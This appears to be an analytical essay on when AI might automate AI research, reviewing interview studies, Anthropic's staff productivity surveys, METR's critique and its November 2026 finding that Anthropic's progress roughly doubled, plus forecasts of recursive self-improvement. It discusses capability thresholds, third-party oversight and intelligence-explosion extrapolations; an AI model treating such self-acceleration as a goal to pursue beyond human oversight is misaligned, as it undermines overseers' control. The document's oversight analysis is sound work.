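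The sceptics' milestones look less close. The PhD student with the long-tail argument had asked for an AI that could propose a new idea for post-training (the training that follows pre-training) and show that it worked on a model of about 30 billion parameters. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something similar in October by asking AI agents to find a new training method that would match one from a recent human paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results with a single method for comparison, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, they roughly fit what the student would have predicted, that AI does much better at carrying out research than at inventing something new.

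### Two earlier sets of interviews

Two smaller studies covered some of the same questions before Field and colleagues did their interviews. Participants in the smaller studies were reacting to the models of 2024, so their answers are now mostly useful as history.

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers, only three of whom worked or had recently worked at large industry labs. He asked how AI would change their work over the next five years. Two expected only modest help with routine programming. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected agents that could implement whole experiments from a plain-English description and might automate at least half of their current work. All eight thought automation before 2029 would mainly affect coding and debugging, and people would still produce hypotheses and analyse results.

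The optimists' forecasts look better so far. One participant considered a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit over five years. Less than two years later, Redwood Research's sceptical estimate of the gain at Anthropic was about 55%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and one lab may not be typical, but the upper limit now looks low. It is too early to judge the prediction that people would keep control of hypotheses until 2029, although forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 reject it.

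All five participants in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) were current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024, interviewers asked them about the effects of full automation, not its timing. Participants had to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. In this scenario, research labour increases 900-fold while computing power keeps growing at its usual rate.

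The participants thought AI progress might then go between 2 and 20 times faster, but stressed that they were very uncertain. The most cautious expected ten years of ordinary progress to take four or five years, while the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, but they disagreed about how much more AI could get out of the same chips. One guessed that better experimental design would speed up experiments by 15%, and another guessed it would make them two to four times faster.

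Forethought recruited the five through professional contacts and considered them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their estimates still differed by about a factor of ten for a scenario in which the interviewers had specified what the AI could do. Insiders who agreed on a date for automated AI research would therefore still have plenty to disagree about.

### Staff polls and the missing distribution

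An intern at METR informally polled its staff about when AI could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. More than half had median dates before the end of 2030. The intern guessed that about 80% of all staff had medians before 2030, but warned that the method wasn't very robust.

The 80% is an estimated share of people, and it's easy to misread as an 80% chance that such AI will arrive before 2030. If four in five employees each had a median in late 2029, each would give only slightly more than a 50% chance of it arriving before 2030. The published result doesn't distinguish this case from one where their medians are in 2027. The milestone is also quite different from automating AI research. One reader pointed out that people disagree about how hard remote jobs are, and asked instead for dates for AI that substantially speeds up AI R&D.

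METR's staff are not lab insiders either. METR doesn't train frontier models, and its staff see inside a lab only as far as the lab allows. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence in its November report on the company. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but hadn't worked on the report or seen the unredacted version, wrote in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's staff may still share some of the labs' assumptions, because Salvaggio describes the organisation as independent but closely tied to the industry it monitors.

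No public poll gives the distribution of dates by which staff at any one frontier lab expect automated AI research. Conjecture has surveyed its employees about their timelines, but it is a smaller AI company rather than a frontier lab. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes technical staff from frontier companies alongside academics, economists and policy experts, so it doesn't show the spread of opinion inside one company.

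Field has proposed that CAISI, a US government centre for AI, run a standing programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the top companies. If the interviewers defined a milestone and asked each researcher for the probability of reaching it by the end of each year, they could produce the distribution his own study lacks.

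## What lab staff say their models can already do

Anthropic has not published its employees' timelines, but it has published surveys of what they think its current models can do. In early 2026 it asked 16 technical staff how much more productive Claude Opus 4.6 made them, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%.

Disagreement this large could put two colleagues' forecasts almost two years apart, even if they use the same model every day and accept the same forecasting method. If Kokotajlo's calculation for Automated Coder started from 1.3x instead of his own 2x, it would put the milestone about 30 months away, while starting from 8x would put it about 7 months away. These aren't the dates the staff would give, because they reported their overall productivity and Kokotajlo's method uses the speedup in coding.

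### The 16-person survey

Anthropic ran the survey to help decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed its entry-level researcher threshold. The model passed most of the company's automated tests, so they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey, which asked staff whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, assuming its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) improved.

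Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles, although it acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

Eleven of the 16 said the model was unlikely to replace a junior researcher within three months, three said it was likely to, and two said it already could. Some of the last five seemed to contradict themselves. For example, someone could say the model would replace a junior researcher but also that it probably couldn't handle a week-long task, even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Its final count was 0 out of 16.

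The median productivity gain was 100% (2x), and the mean was 152%. Several people thought the model had enough "raw power" for the junior job and said it sometimes finished a week's work in under a day with some hand-holding. They also said it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to change its plans when it learned something new.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D as very low. Anthropic was more hesitant in the system card, the document on abilities and risks that it publishes with each model. There it described "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. It also prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had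 crossed the threshold.

### METR's objections

METR saw the survey's questions and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. One of its more serious objections was that the answer options were too coarse. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have ticked that box whether they each saw a 1% chance or a 45% chance, and a 45% chance of automating a researcher's job within three months would be worrying. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

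METR also doubted that staff can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its early 2025 experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower (Kwa, 2026). Their inexperience with the tools was part of the reason, and both tools and users have improved since. Subtracting 40 points from every self-report today would be wrong, but the experiment shows that skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

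METR considered its other complaints minor. The sample was only 16 people. Staff read at the start of the survey that their answers would help rule the next tier of safeguards in or out, and the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a more capable model. METR read summaries of these conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure, but people may be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. Nobody knows how many of the other 11 would have changed their minds if Anthropic had talked to them too.

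Even then, one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. In May, METR (2026) called this a miscount and said it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, so it at least allowed these criticisms to appear.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field, which METR found more convincing than the survey. More broadly, METR worried that Anthropic had asked about the wrong thing. If AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously before AI replaced anyone.

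### Mythos Preview and the fourfold gain

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic didn't talk to the respondents about their answers this time, but it suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

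Five out of 18 is a slightly smaller share than the five out of 16 who initially gave such answers about Opus 4.6, though Mythos Preview was clearly a stronger model and scored above the previous trend on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. With samples this small, the similarity could be due to chance. Staff may also expect more of a "replacement" as they get used to better models, in which case Anthropic would learn little about how fast its models are improving by repeating the question.

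By then Anthropic's policy had a higher threshold. To meet it, a model had to be able to replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched them work, and used the survey of 18 as supporting evidence.

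In a separate poll in March, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median estimate was about 4x, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The sample was eight times larger than the one METR had criticised, but the answers were still people's impressions of their own work. Anthropic said it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research on self-reports.

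In the system card, Anthropic used the poll to argue that progress had not doubled, because a fourfold gain for staff speeds up progress much less than fourfold. It also had some evidence that staff overestimate what the model contributes. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

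### What a real fourfold gain would imply

Greenblatt worked out what the 4x figure would imply if every technical employee worked four times faster at everything. He considers such a speedup very unlikely, and Redwood Research reports his impression that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x.

If he believed it, his median for AI R&D parity would fall from five years away to about 2.5, and his median for Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. Faster progress alone can't explain all of the Automated Coder change. By his formula, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast as it would be without AI, rather than about 1.2 times, which would shorten the four years to roughly 2.7.

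The rest of the change comes from Greenblatt's estimate of how far current models are from full automation. An AI as valuable as quadrupling every employee's speed would already have to do most of their work, including much of what he thinks it does badly. If current models were that valuable, he would conclude that they are much closer to full automation than he had believed.

An Anthropic employee who believes in 4x in this strong sense should therefore probably forecast much earlier dates than Greenblatt does, unlike one who only means that last month's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. When Greenblatt wrote, Anthropic hadn't said which question it had asked. The wording it published later excludes side projects that nobody would have bothered with before, but leaves unclear whether the extra output was as valuable as the rest.

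Greenblatt also objected to Anthropic's argument that any speedup in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, and so couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would do. Redwood Research considers this reasoning backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

He would like Anthropic to publish its exact survey questions and the estimates of named leaders, or let a third party run the survey. He would also rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a representative sample. That would reduce confusion, but these employees probably think about AI forecasting more than their colleagues do and may already have settled views.

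### Estimating the gain from code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa, who works at METR, used it to estimate how much more research people get done, without asking them how productive they feel. The simplest version of the estimate assumes that

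research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β),

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83 times as much research.

Kwa shows that this result barely depends on how easily code can substitute for other work. It depends much more on β, and 0.5 is only roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable. The formula gives 1.7x if researchers used to spend a quarter of their time coding and 4.8x if they spent three quarters. That range includes the median answer in Anthropic's poll, and its lower end is only slightly above Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x.

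The extra code may also be worth less than the old code. AI can use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8x and 2.1x. People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

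Kwa's estimate is about 2.5x, and others at METR disagree. I think the code count is more useful as a check on the survey than as a replacement for it, because converting lines of code into research output still requires a guess about the value of those lines.

### Grading Claude's work by difficulty

*When AI builds itself* also includes a graph of how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks of different difficulty. Another copy of Claude reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to a computing cluster, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting that was crashing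 tens of thousands of training jobs.

The note under the graph explains how Claude judges success, but not how sessions are sorted by difficulty. Engineers also choose what to give Claude, so part of the rise could come from engineers learning which tasks it does well. The graph also leaves out the most senior kind of work that Anthropic describes, deciding which problems are worth working on. Even if the success rate reached 100%, people could still be making all of those decisions.

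Anthropic tested a small part of this judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A Claude judge that knew how the session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. For 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. If those rates hold generally, about two thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be detours for the judge to prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions more than half the time.

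Anthropic concedes that large gaps remain in choosing goals, and that it's unclear whether today's training methods can close them. But it argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. It thinks AI labs are likely heading towards compounding efficiency gains, with people still setting the direction, and that full recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A colleague could accept every number in the document and still reject that last claim, if they think progress depends more on rare good ideas than on this kind of fixing.

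### 349 technical workers outside the company surveys

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students and founders. It tried to separate how much faster AI made people from how much more valuable their work became, which can be very different. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Her week's tasks would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, but the website may add almost nothing to her research.

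The median respondent to METR's survey reported a 3x gain in speed. METR also asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic's 4x looks more like the answers about speed, although its staff were also using a stronger model that wasn't publicly available.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it studied. They know about the experiment in which developers overestimated their gains, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. It may instead have made them too cautious, or their work may benefit less from AI. At the other extreme, seven people answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

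On one of the value questions, respondents also gave figures for other years. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The gain over 1x more than tripled in the first year, doubling about every seven months, but respondents expected it to grow by only half in the second. If the gain instead doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding, the figure for March 2027 would be more than 6x. Respondents may misremember 2025, but they seem to expect a slowdown that the most aggressive forecasters don't.

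METR found participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its staff's professional contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded. Some lab employees may have taken part, but METR doesn't report their answers separately, so the survey can't show whether they see larger gains than other technical workers. METR recommends repeating the survey inside the major AI companies and asking managers or productivity researchers there about the value of other people's work.

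### Anthropic's evidence after the surveys

By September, Anthropic had stopped presenting a staff survey as evidence on this question. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead relies on daily use of the model, an index of benchmark scores, internal measures of research speed and a new test called CoBench. For CoBench, Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of its codebase, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

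This answers part of METR's criticism, since a test with known solutions doesn't depend on how productive anyone feels. But Anthropic still says the most significant factor in its decision that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its staff was their experience of using the model. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on CoBench than the earlier Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the test might be at fault.

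Anthropic removed many of its measures of research speed from the public version of its August Risk Report because it considered them sensitive. Readers of that version can't check the staff's impressions against those measures.

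## An outside check on one lab's claims in November 2026

METR did read the private version of that report, along with a great deal of other confidential Anthropic data. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much AI had contributed. On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was probably the main reason.

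### What METR could see and what it could publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's longer list of the material, which includes data on separate stages of training and forecasts of a future model's performance.

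*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. It could analyse the scores in Anthropic's records but couldn't rerun the tests on the newest models.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to mark where its conclusions depended on removed material. That material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a lab gets out of the same chips), details of possible bottlenecks, and the forecasts.

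Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that competitors could use the details to speed up their own work. This is plausible, since a rival would benefit from knowing which techniques worked. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," in METR's words, and some commentators want Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

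METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion on that, and the acceleration estimate doesn't depend on it.

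### From benchmark scores to "twice as fast"

The main measure that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. The original index, designed by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models fail almost all of it and later models pass almost all of it. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. This puts models from 2024 and 2026 on the same scale, even if no single test could usefully compare them.

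METR then needed a date for each model. For a model that Anthropic never released, it could use the day most employees got access. With scores and dates, METR could compare how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Its baseline period started in March 2024.

Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after (these numbers are invented). The ratio is 19 / 10 = 1.9, so the latest year's gain would have taken almost two years at the old pace. METR's actual ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

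A single jump could produce the same ratio. If one unusually good model added 9 points at once and scores otherwise kept rising by 10 points a year, that year's gain would still be 19 points, and the next year's would fall back to 10. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos Preview and was otherwise unchanged. The newer unreleased models make that harder to believe, because they continue the faster trend.

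As Brinsa points out, the confidence interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to make an assumption about how difficulty is distributed, because nobody knows how many points harder a very hard task is than a moderately hard one. If that assumption stretches the top of the scale, recent gains look bigger. Under other reasonable assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

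METR's overall conclusion of "around twice" also draws on the redacted evidence. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making its recent progress look more impressive than it was, which would favour the sceptics. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own series may be the better guide, which would favour the higher estimate. The 1.4 is not an estimate of how much AI is speeding up the other labs, since METR had no comparable access to them.

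METR's choice of baseline is also a problem. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four public measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose roughly two to three times faster than those of other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in early 2025, so METR's baseline mixes slower and faster progress. Some of the 1.9 could therefore come from a new way of training models rather than from AI doing research.

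### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection concerns the chips that researchers use for experiments, so this finding does not refute it.

METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. By October 2026, it thought AI explained most of the faster pace. These views are compatible, because a lab could speed up for one reason and sustain the new pace for another. But METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI are mostly redacted, as Cotra notes.

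Anthropic's staff work with the evidence every day, but they had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. In interviews, one researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI people now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The size of AI's contribution depends on both uncertain numbers. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution alone gives

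1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72,

which is close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues used. METR attached its 80% only to its main conclusion, but the same sum shows how much the answer could move:

| Pace compared with the baseline | Pace from AI alone, if AI caused 50% of the increase | Pace from AI alone, if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
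| 3x | 2x | 2.6x |

Cotra used reasoning similar to Greenblatt's to estimate how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. A lab that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates perhaps 10x today, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The 10x estimate is about twice what Greenblatt's formula gives, because his formula doesn't account for easy ideas running out sooner.

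Cotra finds that 10x fits surprisingly well with reports from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they said the best internal model made them an average of about 12 times faster at their own work in October. The median in Anthropic's March poll was about 4x. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. They have the same problems as the earlier surveys, and people who do their own tasks 12 times faster may still have to wait for training runs. The match with Cotra's figure could easily be a coincidence.

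### What Anthropic and Greenblatt had said before

Anthropic wrote in its public August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated, using figures from the private version, that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

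The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably have pictured a lower number, perhaps 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In this case, the lab's official statement was more conservative than its private view, so people who assume that labs always exaggerate would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

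The figure of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. Under the version in force since July, the company meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

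That depends partly on how strictly one reads the second condition. If AI alone has to double the pace, and AI causes 80% of the increase, then total progress has to be 2.25 times as fast as before, which is above METR's central estimate but well within its uncertainty. If AI only has to be the main reason for a doubling, METR's central estimate is about enough. METR had only called it plausible that Anthropic's July models crossed the early warning threshold.

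Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speedup of at least 1.5x, and the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7x, according to Mowshowitz. METR's figure, which included more internal models, was 1.9x. These estimates all draw on Anthropic's own data, so a flaw in its index could affect them all. METR also tested other ways of analysing the scores and compared the result with evidence that isn't in the system cards.

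Greenblatt, who had no such access, expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. His range follows fairly directly from Redwood Research's April estimate of labour uplift, which his formula converts to a speedup of about 1.18x. METR's central figures imply a speedup of 1.7x, which would require more than twice that uplift. Uplift may have grown a great deal between April and October as the models improved, the April estimate may have been too low, or METR's figures may be too high. If the true pace is 1.3x and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is 1.24x, which is within Greenblatt's range.

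METR's central estimate still counts against him, but it surprised others too. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. He argues that people with inside information had been loudly saying that progress was speeding up, and that outsiders should have expected the hidden data to show the same. Mowshowitz is right about the direction, and that is a good reason to listen to insiders. They were much less helpful about the size of the effect. Staff polls gave 12x for personal productivity, the company's public figure for research was below 2x, and employees disagreed about how much of the speedup to credit to AI.

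### The sceptics' case

METR's conclusion only covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. It does not cover work such as deciding which of twenty research ideas should get computing power. Labs can train models most easily on tasks with a clear right answer, so one would expect models to improve fastest on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. METR listed this among the ways it could be overstating the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the limitation but still considers the central finding significant, because AI appears to be helping researchers build better AI faster.

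A reasonable reply is that much of a lab's daily work is well specified once someone has decided what to do, so faster progress on that work is valuable. But this reply is weakest for research taste, the subject of many of the remaining disagreements.

Benchmark tuning is a related worry. If Anthropic had started training its models harder on benchmark-like tasks in late 2025, the index would have risen faster even if the models' general usefulness hadn't. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes less than its competitors, but this only partly addresses the worry, because Anthropic could still be tuning more than it used to.

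METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reviewed METR's tests of public models and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. Once most of the tests are too easy, a model's position on the index depends on the few hard ones, which makes the estimate noisier but doesn't obviously bias it up or down.

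The redactions are harder to argue about because people disagree about what they conceal. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it published only the part of its argument it was allowed to, and that the full case is stronger. METR said that the redacted evidence informed its conclusions more than the published evidence did. But it also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. Someone who saw everything might therefore be more convinced that something had changed, but still be unable to estimate the size of the change much more precisely.

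Most of the METR staff on the project accepted that progress had roughly doubled, but some who saw the same data didn't. METR's staff had also disagreed about Kwa's estimate in July. At Anthropic, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". The disagreement was therefore within both organisations rather than between optimistic insiders and doubtful outsiders.

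### Why a faster pace doesn't give a date

METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, so in October 2026 AI was mostly helping people do research. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested AI could soon make such contributions. METR published no forecast of when AI will automate Anthropic's research.

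A forecaster needs to know both the pace of progress and how much progress remains to predict a date. Suppose she thinks an automated researcher is six years away at the old pace. If progress stays twice as fast, it will take three years. At 1.3 times the old pace it will take a little over four and a half years, and at three times the old pace it will take two. A colleague who started from 20 years and accepted the same doubling would still expect to wait ten. METR's results should make both forecasts earlier, but can't show which starting estimate was right.

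Forecast dates would be much earlier if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones. METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though the details are redacted. Cotra finds that, on a naive extrapolation, compounding would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a separate extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and says it could be close to fully automating that research by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier after METR's report.

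In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation even if the supply of chips stays fixed.

An explosion requires each step of a loop to be strong enough. Better models have to provide much more research labour, the extra labour has to produce much more research, and the extra research has to produce better models. Davidson thinks METR's evidence is most informative about the first step, since a moderate improvement in the models seems to have produced a lot of additional labour. It is less informative about the second. A doubling rules out the view that a chip shortage would stop faster labour from helping much, but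 chips could still become the limit later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to discover them.

Davidson argues that sceptics must change their minds about the loop. If they accept that progress has sped up but deny that AI provided the labour, they should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought, which strengthens the third step. But a lab could also progress faster by hiring more people or buying more chips for experiments, which wouldn't show that the loop is strong. The disputed 80% therefore matters a lot for forecasts, and it would help to repeat the assessment at a second lab with a different record of hiring and buying chips.

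## Dated predictions and targets from lab leaders

Several lab leaders have given dates for automated AI research, though METR gave none. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimated a chance of about 60% that AI will do AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google DeepMind has reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model reached neither of the company's danger thresholds for AI research.

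Of the three statements, only Clark's is a prediction. He left a 40% chance that it won't happen by then, so if 2029 arrives without it, his estimate may still have been reasonable. OpenAI's date is a target. A company can set a target that it expects to miss, and can also meet one by interpreting it generously. Google DeepMind's finding describes an existing model, so it could be true even if the company's next model crosses the threshold a few months later.

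### Anthropic and "powerful AI" by early 2027

When Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House's science policy office in March 2025, it wrote in its announcement that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Greenblatt, who examined the prediction for Redwood Research in November 2025, noted that the recommendations were also more hedged than the announcement. Anthropic did write in them that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which Greenblatt read as roughly an 80% chance before January 2029.

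Greenblatt took the announcement literally and asked how to tell whether its prediction had come true. He proposed calling it clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously fell short on all three parts of his definition (AI R&D, remote scientific work and remote white-collar jobs). This test is generous to Anthropic, because being right about any one of the three would keep the prediction from being clearly false. He thought AI R&D would be the easiest to judge, at least for people working at the labs.

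He didn't want to wait until July 2027, and Anthropic had published almost no predictions for the period before then. So he wrote some on its behalf by compressing the timetable in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length.

| Date | How much faster research engineers work | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | About an hour and a half of human work |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day |
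| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does the engineering | Virtually everything |

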